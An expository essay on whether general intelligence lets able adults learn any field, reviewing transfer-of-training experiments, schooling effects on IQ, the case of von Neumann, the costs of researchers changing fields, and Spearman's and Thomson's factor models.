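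Starting age matters a great deal for reaching world class in chess. About a quarter of the Argentine players who were serious about chess by 12 became international masters or grandmasters, compared with only one in 55 of the others. The advantage of an early start remained after Gobet and Campitelli allowed for total hours of practice. Children who start early may be keener or more gifted, so the age itself need not be the cause. A late start would matter less in law or medicine, where everyone begins as an adult. But a brilliant physicist who took up chess at 25 would almost certainly never reach the world's top ten. Intelligence tests predict chess skill too weakly to suggest that the top ten are simply the people with the most general ability.

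## Whether training in one subject helps in another: transfer experiments since 1901

People who say that intelligence can "transfer" to any subject may mean that the same ability to learn works on every subject, or that what a person gains from studying one subject helps with the next. The example of Anna's accountancy and programming showed that a person can have a general ability to learn even if nothing carries over from one subject to another. Psychologists have mostly tested whether learning carries over, and it is easy to mistake their results for evidence about the ability itself.

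Plato, quoted in Nisbett's *Can Reasoning Be Taught?*, said that people with a natural talent for calculation are "generally quick at every other kind of knowledge". He also made a claim about training, that even dull people become quicker after studying arithmetic. Schools long taught Latin and geometry partly because teachers believed these subjects strengthened the mind in general, a doctrine known as formal discipline.

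### Identical elements

Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, tested formal discipline on very simple tasks. They measured people's skill at one task, trained them on a similar one and then repeated the first test. For example, some people practised guessing the areas of rectangles, checking the true area after each guess. Before and after this practice, they guessed the areas of other shapes without checking.

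The table gives results for two people, W and T, who were presumably Woodworth and Thorndike themselves. Each figure is the error after training as a percentage of the error before, so 100 means no change and lower figures mean more improvement.

| Trained on | Tested on | W: trained task | W: test | T: trained task | T: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangles and triangles | Irregular shapes of similar size | 38 | 98 | 34 | 34 |
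| Plain weights | Everyday objects of similar weight | 51 | 38 | 59 | 87 |
| Lines up to 1.5 inches long | Lines of 6 to 12 inches | 22 | 147 | 25 | 100 |

Both men improved at everything they practised, but the results on the other tasks ranged from a large improvement to a clear decline. Thorndike and Woodworth reasoned that if practice strengthened a general power of attention or judgement, the benefit would be widespread and fairly even, because everyone had trained in the same way. They proposed instead that practice on one task helps with another only where the two share "identical elements", such as a fact, a habit or a method. For example, every estimate in square centimetres depends on knowing how big a square centimetre is. A woman who had almost no idea cut her error to 38 percent of its former size by looking at four sample areas for two minutes.

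These experiments could only suggest a theory, because they tested so few people and had no untrained group for comparison. They also don't show that transfer is rare, since W improved more on the everyday objects than on the weights he had practised with. The theory is also weak if researchers look for the shared element only after they see an improvement, because they will always find one.

Thorndike's *Mental Discipline in High School Studies* (1924) tested whether some school subjects improve reasoning more than others. About 8,500 American pupils took a reasoning test and, a year later, another version of it. Thorndike compared the gains of pupils whose timetables differed in one subject, such as Latin in place of shopwork. The subject made little difference. Pupils who scored highest at the start gained the most, whatever they studied. Thorndike concluded that Latin had a reputation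 for training the mind because good thinkers had chosen to take it.

He couldn't assign pupils to subjects at random, and a year may be too short for a subject to have its full effect. All the pupils were at school, so his comparison couldn't show whether school as a whole improves reasoning.

### Jaeggi's working-memory training

A century after the first experiments, psychologists tried to train general mental capacity directly. They focused on working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. People with more working memory tend to do better on tests of fluid reasoning. If reasoning depends on working memory, training working memory should improve reasoning.

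Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues reported in *Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory* (2008) that volunteers did better on tests of fluid intelligence after practising a task called the dual n-back for about 25 minutes a day. The volunteers heard a series of letters while a square moved around a screen, and had to respond whenever the letter or the position matched the one n steps earlier. With n set at 2, someone who hears K, R, K responds to the second K. The program raised n as the player improved.

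Groups that trained for 8, 12, 17 or 19 days improved more on reasoning puzzles than people who had not trained, and longer training brought larger gains. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* (2023) estimates that the effect accounts for 7 percent of the variance in intelligence scores.

But the comparison groups had only taken the tests twice. People who have trained for weeks may try harder on the second test, or expect to do better. To rule this out, researchers need an active control group, which spends the same time on another demanding task. David Moody pointed out in 2009 that most of the volunteers had 10 minutes for a reasoning test designed to take 45, so they may only have become faster at the easy puzzles. The group with the shortest training had also taken a different test from the others, which weakens the claim that more training produced larger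 gains.

In *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence* (2013), Thompson, Waskom and colleagues repeated the experiment with longer training and both kinds of control group. Twenty young adults practised the n-back for 20 sessions, 19 practised following several moving objects on a screen, and 19 did no training. The n-back group's score on the trained task more than doubled, but its average on a 17-item reasoning test went from 13.3 to 13.2. On another reasoning test, the object-tracking group gained more than the n-back group.

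The volunteers had an average IQ of about 120. Before training, their n-back and reasoning scores correlated at 0.50. Two abilities can therefore correlate across people even when practising one doesn't improve the other. This is a reason to doubt that test scores correlate because practice on one kind of problem improves performance on others.

Other researchers got mixed results. A few found gains in reasoning, but *Dual N-Back Working Memory Training in Healthy Adults* (2016) reports none among people aged 30 to 60 compared with an active control group. *Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory* (Au, Sheehan and colleagues, 2014), a review by Jaeggi's own group, called the evidence on fluid intelligence equivocal. It found an average gain of 0.24 standard deviations from n-back training, or between three and four IQ points.

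### What the trials show together

Psychologists divide transfer into near and far. Near transfer is improvement on tasks similar to the trained one, as when analytic geometry helps with calculus. Far transfer is improvement on dissimilar tasks, as when Latin helps with calculus. The boundary between them is not sharp, because similarity is a matter of degree.

*Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) pooled the results of earlier meta-analyses, covering 332 samples and almost 22,000 people. A typical trial had about 20 people in each group. That is enough to reliably detect a gain of about 0.9 standard deviations, but detecting a gain of 0.3 takes about 175 people per group. A single small trial therefore proves little if it finds no effect, and any large effect it finds is often a fluke.

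The test of near transfer was whether working-memory training improved performance on other memory tasks. The figures are gains over the control group, in standard deviations.

| People trained | All control groups | Active control groups only | Active only, corrected for publication bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typically developing children | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Children with learning disabilities | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
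| Adults | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Older adults | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

Publication bias arises because trials with disappointing results are less likely to be published. Reviewers can estimate its effect by checking whether small published trials show larger gains than big ones, as they will if small trials that failed are missing. After reviewers corrected for this bias, they still found that the training helped somewhat with other memory tasks.

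The average gain from far transfer, to abilities such as reasoning and language, was small before any correction. It fell to zero when Sala and colleagues counted only comparisons with active control groups and corrected for publication bias. The remaining differences between kinds of training, and between children and adults, were no larger than chance would produce. Aksayli, Sala and Gobet (2019), in *The cognitive and academic benefits of Cogmed*, also found near-zero far transfer across 50 studies of Cogmed, a commercial working-memory program.

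Sala and colleagues' method slightly favors estimates near zero, because when their main check for publication bias showed no clear effect, they generally chose the corrected estimate nearest to zero. They may therefore have missed a very small benefit, but hardly a large one. They also claimed more than their data support when they called the lack of generalization "an invariant of human cognition", because they pooled only gains measured immediately after training, and most of these programs are short compared with a school education.

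The near-transfer results give some support to the theory of identical elements. In *Working memory training in typically developing children*, Sala and Gobet found that the gains were proportional to the similarity between the trained task and the test. Similarity was measured independently of where the gains appeared, which partly answers the complaint that the theory can explain any result.

### Chess and music lessons

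The trials that Sala and colleagues pooled for far transfer included chess and music lessons. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* reports that chess lessons were associated with a gain of about a third of a standard deviation in school results and mental tests, and music lessons with about half that. But most of the comparison groups had no special activity, and better-designed studies found smaller gains.

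John Jerrim and colleagues published a much larger trial in 2016, covering 100 English primary schools. Half the schools, chosen at random, gave pupils aged nine and ten about 30 hours of chess lessons. A year later, those pupils did no better in national mathematics tests than pupils at the other schools.

Glenn Schellenberg (2004) assigned 144 six-year-olds to a school year of keyboard, singing or drama lessons, or to no lessons. The music groups gained 7 IQ points and the others 4.3. A later English trial with about 900 pupils compared music workshops with drama workshops and found no difference in mathematics or reading. Emmanuel Bigand and Barbara Tillmann reanalysed the pooled music trials in 2022 and argued that music training has a small benefit. The dispute continues, but it concerns effects of a few IQ points at most.

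### Market arithmetic in Kolkata and Delhi

Training can fail to carry over even between two kinds of arithmetic. In *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics* (2025), Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied 1,436 children who worked in markets in Kolkata and Delhi and 471 pupils from nearby schools who had no experience of selling. Researchers posed as customers. For example, one might ask for 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram and 1.4 kilograms of onions at 15, then pay with a 200-rupee note. The child had to work out the price of the potatoes (16 rupees) and of the onions (21 rupees), add the two and give 163 rupees in change.

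In the first two rounds of the research, at least 95 percent of the market children got each of these sales right by the second attempt, nearly always in their heads. But only 32 percent of those in Kolkata and 15 percent of those in Delhi could divide a three-digit number by a single digit on a standard school test. Most of the market children were still at school, and nearly all the rest had attended school in the past.

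The pupils with no selling experience had the opposite difficulty. In Delhi, 56 percent could do the division. But when the researchers asked them to work out in their heads how much money a boy had left after buying two vegetables, only 1 percent answered correctly at the first attempt, compared with 36 percent of the market children. Many of the pupils multiplied by writing out long additions or counting tally marks. The market children often used rounding, working out 11 × 43 as 10 × 43 plus 43.

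Banerjee and colleagues tested several other explanations. Paying children for correct answers made no clear difference, and encouragement made the market children less anxious but no more accurate. The team couldn't assign children to markets or schools, so the groups also differed in other ways. In the second round, for instance, the school group was about a grade ahead.

The paper's title is a little too strong for some of its results. When the market children heard problems with the same numbers, they solved 72 percent of those set in a familiar situation and 64 percent of those without one. The school pupils in Delhi solved 96 percent of hypothetical sales problems when they had paper and unlimited time. So some arithmetic carried over, and much of the gap came from speed and method. School and market methods both rely on tens and units, yet few children used what they knew of one to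 help with the other, which is harder for the theory of identical elements to explain. A shared element seems to help only if the learner recognises it, and someone much more able might recognise it more often. None of these trials tested people in the top 1 percent separately.

### A year of school and a few IQ points

The strongest evidence that learning can improve ability more broadly comes from ordinary schooling. People who spend longer in education score higher on intelligence tests, but this could be because clever people stay longer. In *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018) pooled 142 estimates from studies that tried to separate this explanation from the effect of schooling itself, using three kinds of comparison.

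| Comparison | IQ points per extra year of school |
|---|---|
| People with the same earlier test score who stayed in education for different lengths of time | 1.2 |
| People just before and after a law raised the school-leaving age | 2.1 |
| Children born just before and after the cut-off date for starting school | 5.2 |

In the Association for Psychological Science's *One Year of School Comes With an IQ Bump, Meta-Analysis Shows*, Ritchie puts the overall gain from a year of school at 1 to 5 IQ points. The gains appeared in all the broad types of ability that the studies measured, and lasted into old age. A few weeks of n-back training does not produce such broad and lasting gains.

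It is less clear whether education raises g itself. A 2015 study by Stuart Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary looked at 1,091 Scots who had taken an intelligence test at 11 and a set of tests at about 70. The results were best explained by education improving performance on particular tests directly, without raising g. School teaches vocabulary, arithmetic and the habit of working through abstract puzzles, and intelligence tests draw on all of these. If so, the gain would come from the many identical elements that schoolwork and the tests share. The study covered only one group of Scots, born in 1936, so it can't settle the question.

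We also can't multiply the estimates by the number of years in a long professional training to predict its effect on very able people. Laws on the school-leaving age mostly affect pupils who would otherwise have left early, and a tenth year of education may have a larger effect than a twentieth.

### Two years of graduate training

Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett, in *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* (1988), studied adults much more like the people in the learnability claim. They tested graduate students in law, medicine, psychology and chemistry on everyday problems. They asked, for example, why the best new baseball player of the year usually does worse in his second season. A good answer is that an exceptional first season is partly luck, which is unlikely to last.

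After two years, psychology students had improved by roughly 70 percent on problems about statistics and research methods, and medical students had improved substantially too. Students of law, medicine and psychology all got better at problems about what follows from an "if" statement. Chemistry students didn't improve on either kind of problem. Chemistry is hardly easier than psychology, so the effort of studying can't have caused the gains. Psychologists and doctors must constantly reason from uncertain evidence about people, while chemists can usually control their experiments well enough to avoid that uncertainty.

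Nisbett had found with other colleagues that even short lessons on the law of large numbers, the rule that large samples are more reliable than small ones, improved people's reasoning about everyday events. When the lesson used examples from one area of life, people improved just as much in areas it had not mentioned. Learning the rule from examples in sport and applying it to medicine, for example, is far transfer if we judge by subject matter, but near transfer if we judge by the rule. The improvement is consistent with Thorndike's theory if an abstract rule counts as an element.

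### Which kind of transfer survives

People can apply a widely useful rule from one subject to another, so someone who knows statistics has a head start in economics, epidemiology and parts of law. But there is little evidence that studying any one subject hard improves a general ability that helps with everything else, and the best trials count against it. The closest thing to such evidence is that schooling raises IQ by a few points a year, but those gains may come from many particular skills.

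A single ability to learn could work on every subject even if training in one subject didn't help in another. Sala and colleagues themselves use this idea to explain why some people excel in several fields. They suggest that such people take in knowledge faster and better than others, so they don't need transfer between fields. Thorndike's results fit this explanation, since the pupils who reasoned best gained most in any subject. But separate abilities that tend to be high in the same people would also explain these results, so they don't establish that there is a single ability to learn.

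In practice, the brilliant physicist who might have become a barrister would have to learn contract law from the beginning, like everyone else. She would rely on learning it quickly, with some help from the logic and statistics she already knew.

Thorndike and Woodworth measured how well people performed a second task after training on a first, but not how fast they could then learn the second. They noticed this limitation themselves, and most later researchers have not fixed it. Training might bring no immediate benefit and still shorten later learning. John Bransford and Daniel Schwartz made this objection in 1999, arguing that in most transfer tests people must solve a problem without the chance to look things up or learn from mistakes. A better test would be to train only one of two equally able groups in another profession, then put both through the same full course and count the hours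 each needed. Without such a test, we can't tell how much adults who succeed in a new field owe to their ability and how much to what they learned in the old one.

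## Adults who change fields: von Neumann, a company of generalists, and research papers

Adults who move from one demanding field to another do nearly what the learnability claim describes. But they choose when and where to move, and those who fail in the second field seldom become well known. We can trust the evidence only to the extent that someone counted the failures. Much of the evidence about the most famous example, the mathematician John von Neumann, consists of stories colleagues told after his death.

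### Von Neumann's range

The Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann (1903–1957) gave quantum mechanics a rigorous mathematical form, largely founded game theory (the mathematics of strategy between opponents), worked on the atomic bomb and helped to design early computers. Admirers cite him as proof that one person can master anything, and some AI forecasters imagine machines as copies of him.

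Paul Halmos, a mathematician who had been von Neumann's assistant, counted more than 150 papers in von Neumann's collected works. About 60 are on pure mathematics, about 60 on applied mathematics (including statistics, game theory and computing) and about 20 on physics. Only a handful fall outside these groups, and some of those are mathematical too.

This is an enormous range for a mathematician, but nearly all of it depends on one kind of skill. Von Neumann would take a loosely stated idea, define it exactly and work out what followed before anyone else did. We can't judge from his papers whether he would have made a good surgeon or novelist. Better evidence that the smartest people could learn almost any demanding job is his degree in chemical engineering, which he took in Zurich, largely to please his father, while finishing a doctorate in mathematics in Budapest.

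Von Neumann may also have had weaknesses. His biographer Norman Macrae reports that he was poor at picturing shapes, rarely remembered names and often failed to recognise people who knew him. As a child he had a music teacher and an Italian governess, but neither seems to have taught him much. Nobody tested these abilities, but such an uneven profile would fit what researchers found among the gifted children in SMPY.

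### Tutors, a computer design and a recitation

Von Neumann had an unusual education as well as unusual ability. Tutors and governesses taught him at home until he was ten. László Rátz, the mathematics teacher at his secondary school, then arranged for a young university mathematician, Michael Fekete, to teach him privately. The lessons continued throughout his eight years at the school. When he was about 17, he and Fekete wrote his first published paper, which was on Fekete's speciality. We can't know what he would have achieved with ordinary schooling. But his two younger brothers grew up in the same household and neither became a famous scientist, so his upbringing can't fully explain his achievements.

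Von Neumann also gets more credit for the computer than he probably deserves. Engineers call the standard design, which keeps the program and the data in the same memory, the von Neumann architecture. J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly had built ENIAC, an early computer, at the University of Pennsylvania and were already planning its successor when von Neumann visited them. He wrote a report on the new design, and his colleague Herman Goldstine circulated it with only von Neumann's name on the title page. Mauchly later complained that the report had put his and Eckert's logic into different words. Von Neumann probably added some ideas, such as letting a program change the memory addresses in its instructions, but he did not invent the design alone.

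Some of the most popular stories about von Neumann's mind have little support. One is that he could divide eight-digit numbers in his head at age six. Halmos repeated it in 1973 as an example of the tales that nobody could verify. Goldstine wrote that he once tested von Neumann's memory by asking how *A Tale of Two Cities* began, and that von Neumann recited it for ten minutes or more. According to Macrae, von Neumann had memorized the opening pages years earlier to improve his English. Remembering them for so long is impressive, but it doesn't show that he could recite any book he had read.

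### Why famous polymaths are weak evidence

Even if every story about von Neumann were true, we would be looking at him only because he succeeded. Suppose that 100,000 gifted people each work in five unrelated fields, and that each person has a one in ten chance of outstanding success in each field, regardless of how they do in the others. On average, one person will succeed in all five (0.1⁵ is 1 in 100,000), and about 59,000 will succeed in none. Biographers will write about the one who succeeded in all five, and readers may conclude that a genius can succeed at anything, even though success in one field didn't affect anyone's chances in another.

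To find out whether real life resembles the example, we would need to know how many equally gifted people tried a second field and failed, and a list of polymaths leaves them out. Galton's argument that people make too much of specialities has the same problem, because he based it on eminent men. SMPY avoids it because the researchers chose the children at about 12, before anyone knew how their careers would turn out.

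Early success also brings chances that other people don't get. Goldstine arranged von Neumann's visit to the ENIAC team because von Neumann was already a celebrated mathematician. An unknown chemist with the same ability would probably not have seen the plans for the machine.

Von Neumann's career proves that at least one person could do outstanding work across a wide range of mathematical subjects. It is much weaker evidence about the tens of millions of adults in the top 1 percent, and it doesn't show whether he had one general capacity or several separate abilities that all happened to be exceptional.

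### Lightcone's generalists

An employer who watches staff learn unfamiliar work sees some of the failures as well as the successes. Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone, which operates the discussion website LessWrong and a conference campus called Lighthaven. Most of its full-time staff have the title "generalist", and one person may write software and fix an overflowing toilet in the same year. Lightcone has a rule that people should not delegate tasks they don't know how to do, so they keep having to learn new ones.

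Habryka's *There are only four skills* (2026), an essay on LessWrong, draws on this experience to argue that "smart people can learn almost anything". He thinks general intelligence explains most of the difference in how well people perform, followed by conscientiousness. He also thinks people with four years' experience in an industry do about as well as equally intelligent and conscientious people with twenty.

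But some of his clever colleagues struggled badly with particular tasks. To explain this, he divides all work into four categories. He claims that anyone who is good at one task can become "expert-level within 6 months" at any other task in the same category, but that moving to a different category takes much longer. He calls the theory wild speculation. The table gives some of his examples.

| Category | Kinds of work | Moving within the category | Coming from outside |
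|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Writing, interface design, interior design, legal argument | A very smart interface designer matches the firm's lawyers after three months | At least a year for a programmer who writes badly |
| Technical | Programming, mathematical proof, structural calculation | An economics student learns to program in three months | Often years for someone trained in law or history |
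| Management | Hiring, giving feedback, office politics | No example | A year or more for an engineer |
| Physical | Sport, dance, building work | Top athletes change sports | At least a year for a philosophy student |

He added the last two categories after his team ran into difficulty. He was bad at managing people when he first tried it, and so were the colleagues he asked to do it. When Lightcone renovated a hotel, the staff were good at many of the planning and management tasks, but none of them could do the contractors' physical labour. Habryka told one commenter that the essay was really about the limits of relying on generalists.

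The six-month claim is also less dramatic than it sounds. In the comments, Habryka says he means working ten or eleven hours a day, about six days a week. He puts the total at around 1,800 hours, which is more than many people work in a year. By professional level, he means the level of someone with a degree from a top university and about two years of work experience. That is close to the standard of a competent working professional, but he allows far less time than people normally take to reach it.

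Habryka's evidence for the categories is uneven. The research he cites on ability tilt supports a division between mathematical and verbal work. But he puts writing and visual design in the same category, and one commenter replied that good writers are often poor visual designers. SMPY's spatial test scores predicted people's achievements separately from their verbal scores, which suggests that the commenter is right and that "design" combines at least two abilities. For the physical category, Habryka lists athletes who reached the top in two sports, such as Rebecca Romero, who won Olympic medals in rowing and cycling. These examples have the same weakness as the von Neumann example, because nobody has counted the rowers who tried cycling and failed.

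Even when both fields are in the same category, an interface designer who learns law quickly may be using what she knows about arranging information for a reader, or she may have strong verbal ability. Experiments have found little far transfer, in which learning one task improves performance on a very different one, so ability is the likelier explanation when the two tasks have little in common.

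### What the commenters objected

A programmer who replied to *There are only four skills* thought he could complete a mathematics degree but doubted he could reach a working mathematician's level in six months. Habryka largely agreed, and called research mathematics one of the hardest things a person can attempt. He added that people two or three standard deviations above average could learn the material of an undergraduate degree in six to nine months of focused study. His example was Scott Young, who worked through MIT's computer science curriculum on his own in just under a year.

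Habryka also mentioned Aubrey de Grey, who is known for his work on ageing. In 2018 de Grey made progress on a problem open since 1950, which asks how many colours it takes to colour a plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Mathematicians had long known that the answer was at least four, and he proved that it was at least five. Another commenter suspected that this kind of problem requires less background theory than most research. De Grey is also one success among an unknown number of amateurs who have worked on famous problems.

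Other commenters thought Habryka underestimated what experts know. A mechanical engineer wrote that a bright newcomer can finish a simple project well, but that experts solve problems the newcomer wouldn't even notice. Someone who had founded a sensor company said they lost two years, a few million dollars and eventually the company because they had failed to ask one question about the market. Mistakes like these may not show for years, so an employer who judges a new recruit after six months can easily miss them. Some fields also offer little practice in that time, and one reader pointed out that six months on a farm usually produces one crop.

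One commenter said that most very able adults would fail to master skills such as chess, radiology, the piano or an unrelated language even in two years. In another exchange, Habryka conceded that his theory does not cover concert musicians, who often start at about five and practise throughout childhood. He also accepted that a person can't catch up with experts who are far more intelligent. These concessions limit his claim to competence rather than world-class skill.

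The most damaging objection came from a commenter, who suggested that Habryka has learned, without noticing, which tasks a generalist can pick up in six months, and no longer assigns the others. The commenter proposed testing this with tasks such as becoming governor of California and writing a good novel. If Habryka does avoid unsuitable tasks, his staff at Lightcone would rarely fail, whether they could learn 90 percent of professional work or 30 percent. A fairer trial would use tasks chosen at random from a list drawn up in advance, and have outside experts grade the results without knowing who did the work.

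### Hill and colleagues: 37 million papers

Databases of research papers include the failures, because they list uncited papers alongside famous ones. *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used such data to study what happens when researchers "pivot", or move away from their earlier subjects. It covered 37 million papers from 1970 to 2020 and 1.8 million American patents from 1980 to 2015. It included only people with at least five papers or five patents.

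To measure how far a paper had moved, the team compared the journals it cited with the journals its author had cited over the previous three years. They used

pivot size = 1 − cosine similarity.

Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers match in their proportions. Suppose a researcher's recent papers cited journal A four times and journal B three times, and her new paper cites B three times and C four times. The lists are (4, 3, 0) and (0, 3, 4). Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results gives 9. The length of each list, the square root of the sum of its squares, is 5. The similarity is 9 ÷ (5 × 5), or 0.36, and the pivot size is 1 minus that, or 0.64. Pivot size ranges from 0, for a paper that cites the same journals in the same proportions, to 1, for a paper that cites entirely different journals. For patents, the team used technology classes instead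 of journals.

A paper counted as a hit if it was in the top 5 percent for citations among papers from the same field and year. About 7 percent of the papers with the smallest pivots were hits, compared with about 2 percent of those with the largest. For patents, the figures were about 8 percent and 4 percent. This penalty for larger pivots appeared in nearly every field and has grown over the past five decades.

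A database could create false pivots by treating two people with the same name as one. Hill and colleagues therefore checked the papers of ten authors with pivots above 0.95 by hand against CVs and other public profiles. All ten high-pivot papers belonged to the right person. An anonymous reviewer, in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), questioned the use of journals instead of fields. The penalty remained when the team repeated the analysis with 154 broad fields in place of more than 40,000 journals.

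### Did weaker researchers make the bigger moves?

The penalty might exist because researchers change subject when their work is going badly, or because weaker researchers change subject more often. Hill and colleagues compared papers by the same person to rule out fixed differences between people. The papers further from that person's earlier work still did worse. The penalty appeared among both more and less productive researchers.

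Comparing a person's own papers doesn't solve the problem of timing, because the same person may change subject during a bad period. So the team also looked at retractions, which researchers don't choose and which can force other scientists who built on the retracted paper to find a new direction. The team compared how these scientists' work changed after a retraction with how similar scientists' work changed over the same period. The scientists who had built on a retracted paper moved further from their earlier work, and their later papers had less impact. But a retraction can also damage a scientist's work directly, by discrediting the results it relied on, so the change of subject may not explain the whole decline.

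The Covid pandemic also led researchers to change subjects, this time by drawing them into a new one. The team identified about 95,500 papers on the virus from 2020, by scientists from many fields. Even among these papers, those by researchers who had moved furthest tended to have less impact. The penalty appeared in both events, when researchers moved for outside reasons, so selection is unlikely to explain all of it.

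### Students who change subject before a PhD

Established scientists who change fields leave behind colleagues and a reputation as well as knowledge. Most people applying for a PhD have few colleagues and little reputation to lose. Xiang, David and colleagues (2026), in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, studied 171,347 applications to a large American research university between 2013 and 2023. In 38.5 percent, the applicant wanted to enter a different field from their previous degree. The team measured the distance between the fields by comparing the words that researchers in each field use in their abstracts.

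Applicants who changed fields had slightly lower undergraduate grades, averaging 3.53 on a four-point scale compared with 3.61 for the others. After allowing for grades, test scores and other differences, the average change of field lowered the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points, from a base of 15 percent.

The students who changed fields and got in also graduated more slowly. At any point in the course, those still enrolled were graduating at a rate 10.7 percent lower than that of comparable students who had stayed in their field. For example, if 30 percent of the remaining students who had stayed in their field graduated in a given year, about 27 percent of those who had changed fields would.

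The average change was modest, roughly the distance from physics to astronomy. Xiang and colleagues' model implies a graduation rate 21 percent lower for a move from psychology to neuroscience, which is about twice as far. Much longer moves, such as from physics to history, are rare, so we know little about how those students fare.

The students who changed fields published about as many papers as the others and received about as many citations. But the admissions committees may have accepted only the most promising applicants from other fields, which would hide some of the disadvantage of changing fields.

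### Ability, missing knowledge or reputation

Low general ability can't be the main cause of the penalty, because the penalty also appears when researchers are compared with themselves. A lack of some special ability could still play a part. Scientists tend to settle in subjects that suit them, so a move will often take them to one that suits them less. Hill and colleagues had no test scores for their researchers. Xiang and colleagues had students' grades and their mathematical and verbal test scores, but didn't check whether students struggled more in fields that suited their abilities less. So we can't tell how often a lack of special ability contributes to the penalty.

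Reputation could matter because scientists cite people they know, and newcomers to a field know few people in it. In the admissions data, having a referee from the new field seemed to remove about three-quarters of the disadvantage for students who changed subject, although that estimate is uncertain. But there are reasons to doubt that reputation explains most of the penalty. Hill and colleagues found that patents with larger pivots also had less value on the stock market, and investors have little reason to care whether an inventor is well known among specialists. *Evaluating interdisciplinary research* reports that journals and reviewers sometimes favour work that combines fields and sometimes mark it down, but the differences are modest. A lost reputation also doesn't easily explain the students' slower progress after admission.

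The explanation that best fits the evidence is that these researchers lack knowledge of their new field. Those who move far from their previous field make less use of the combinations of earlier work that the new one relies on. The penalty has also grown over time, which fits the rising burden of knowledge that Benjamin Jones, one of Hill's co-authors, found among inventors.

Old knowledge can also lose its value when a field changes. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) examines machine learning after 2013, when a method called deep learning transformed the field. Researchers who kept to their earlier directions published more, but their work had less impact, and this disadvantage grew over a decade. So changing direction can be the better choice when everyone has to learn new methods.

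If the penalty comes from missing knowledge, it should fade as people learn the new field. The main data can't test this properly, because Hill and colleagues compared each paper with only the previous three years of the author's work. A physicist who has spent four years in biology and keeps citing the same biology journals no longer counts as having moved. The team found a similar penalty when they compared papers with all of an author's earlier work, but that comparison also measures how unusual each paper is for its author, not how well the author is doing ten years after a move.

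The PhD students come closer to a test because they took a full course in their new field. They needed longer to finish it, but their publications then showed no clear disadvantage. We would expect this if able people can make up for missing knowledge with proper training. However, a selective university had accepted all of these students, and most had not moved far from their previous field. The scientists who rushed into Covid research had no such training, so we can infer little from the low impact of their papers about whether they could have become competent virologists in five years.

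## How many separate abilities can look like one: Thomson's dice model and its successors

Career records can't show whether people who succeed in two unrelated fields have one general capacity or two separate abilities. Psychologists have looked for the answer mainly in the positive correlations between mental tests. Spearman thought the pattern of these correlations pointed to a single cause, but several later models produce much the same pattern without one.

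### Spearman's hierarchy

Spearman (1904), in *General Intelligence*, compared pupils' ranks in their lessons with their musical talent and their ability to tell two notes apart. At one preparatory school he found these correlations:

| | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
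| English | | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | | | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | | | | | 0.40 |

With one exception, the figures stay level or fall from left to right and from top to bottom. Spearman called this order a hierarchy.

A single common factor would produce it, because each correlation would be the product of two tests' g loadings (a₁, a₂ and so on). For four tests, r₁₃ × r₂₄ is then a₁a₃ × a₂a₄, and r₁₄ × r₂₃ is a₁a₄ × a₂a₃. Both are products of the same four numbers, so

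r₁₃ × r₂₄ − r₁₄ × r₂₃ = 0.

This is the tetrad equation, named after the four tests it involves. Three tests are too few to check the theory, because some set of loadings will nearly always fit their correlations.

If classics and English are tests 1 and 2, and pitch and music are tests 3 and 4, the two products are 0.66 × 0.51 = 0.337 and 0.63 × 0.54 = 0.340, which is an almost perfect fit. With French and mathematics in place of classics and English, the products are 0.332 and 0.257. This fit is worse, but chance could easily cause a gap this large in a small school.

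Spearman concluded that different mental activities correlate because they all draw on "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". The phrase in brackets allows for more than one capacity, but he went on to argue for one. He reasoned that if each ability helped with only a few tests, the correlations would form separate clusters. Languages, for example, would correlate highly with each other and hardly at all with anything else.

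### Thomson's dice

Godfrey Thomson, a British educational psychologist, noticed that this reasoning assumes the clusters never overlap. But visual memory might help with tests A, B and D, and verbal fluency with B, C and E. Thomson (1916) used dice in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor* to show that overlapping abilities can look like a single general ability.

Suppose someone throws ten dice and adds them up, then rethrows five of them and adds up all ten again. Over many repetitions, the two totals correlate 0.5, because they share half their dice. In general, the correlation between two totals is the number of dice they share divided by the square root of the product of the number of dice in each. One of Thomson's imaginary tests used 20 dice and another used 21, with five in common, so their correlation was 5 ÷ √(20 × 21), or 0.244.

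He designed ten such tests, using 145 dice. Of these, 109 counted towards only one test and the other 36 towards two to five each, so none came close to being general. Thomson and his students threw the whole set 36 times, once for each boy in an imaginary class, making 5,220 rolls in all. They then applied Spearman's own criterion, a statistic that should be about 1 when a general factor is present. It averaged 1.04. Thomson calculated that it would take more than a thousand pupils to distinguish his correlations from those produced by a real general factor.

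Spearman objected that Thomson had arranged the dice to get this result. Thomson agreed that the arrangement was not random, but replied that the result would have counted as proof of a general factor under Spearman's method. He also warned readers not to conclude that general ability is a fiction, writing that the mathematics left the question entirely open.

### Random draws from many elements

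An arrangement designed to pass the criterion is a weak alternative to g, because real minds would match it only by luck. Thomson's later version removes this weakness. In *The Factorial Analysis of Human Ability* (1951), he supposes that the mind contains many small elements, which he called bonds, and that each test draws on a random share of them. He left open what the bonds are, though he thought they had something to do with nerve cells. In the simplest version, the bonds are equally important and independent, so a person who is strong in one is no more likely to be strong in another.

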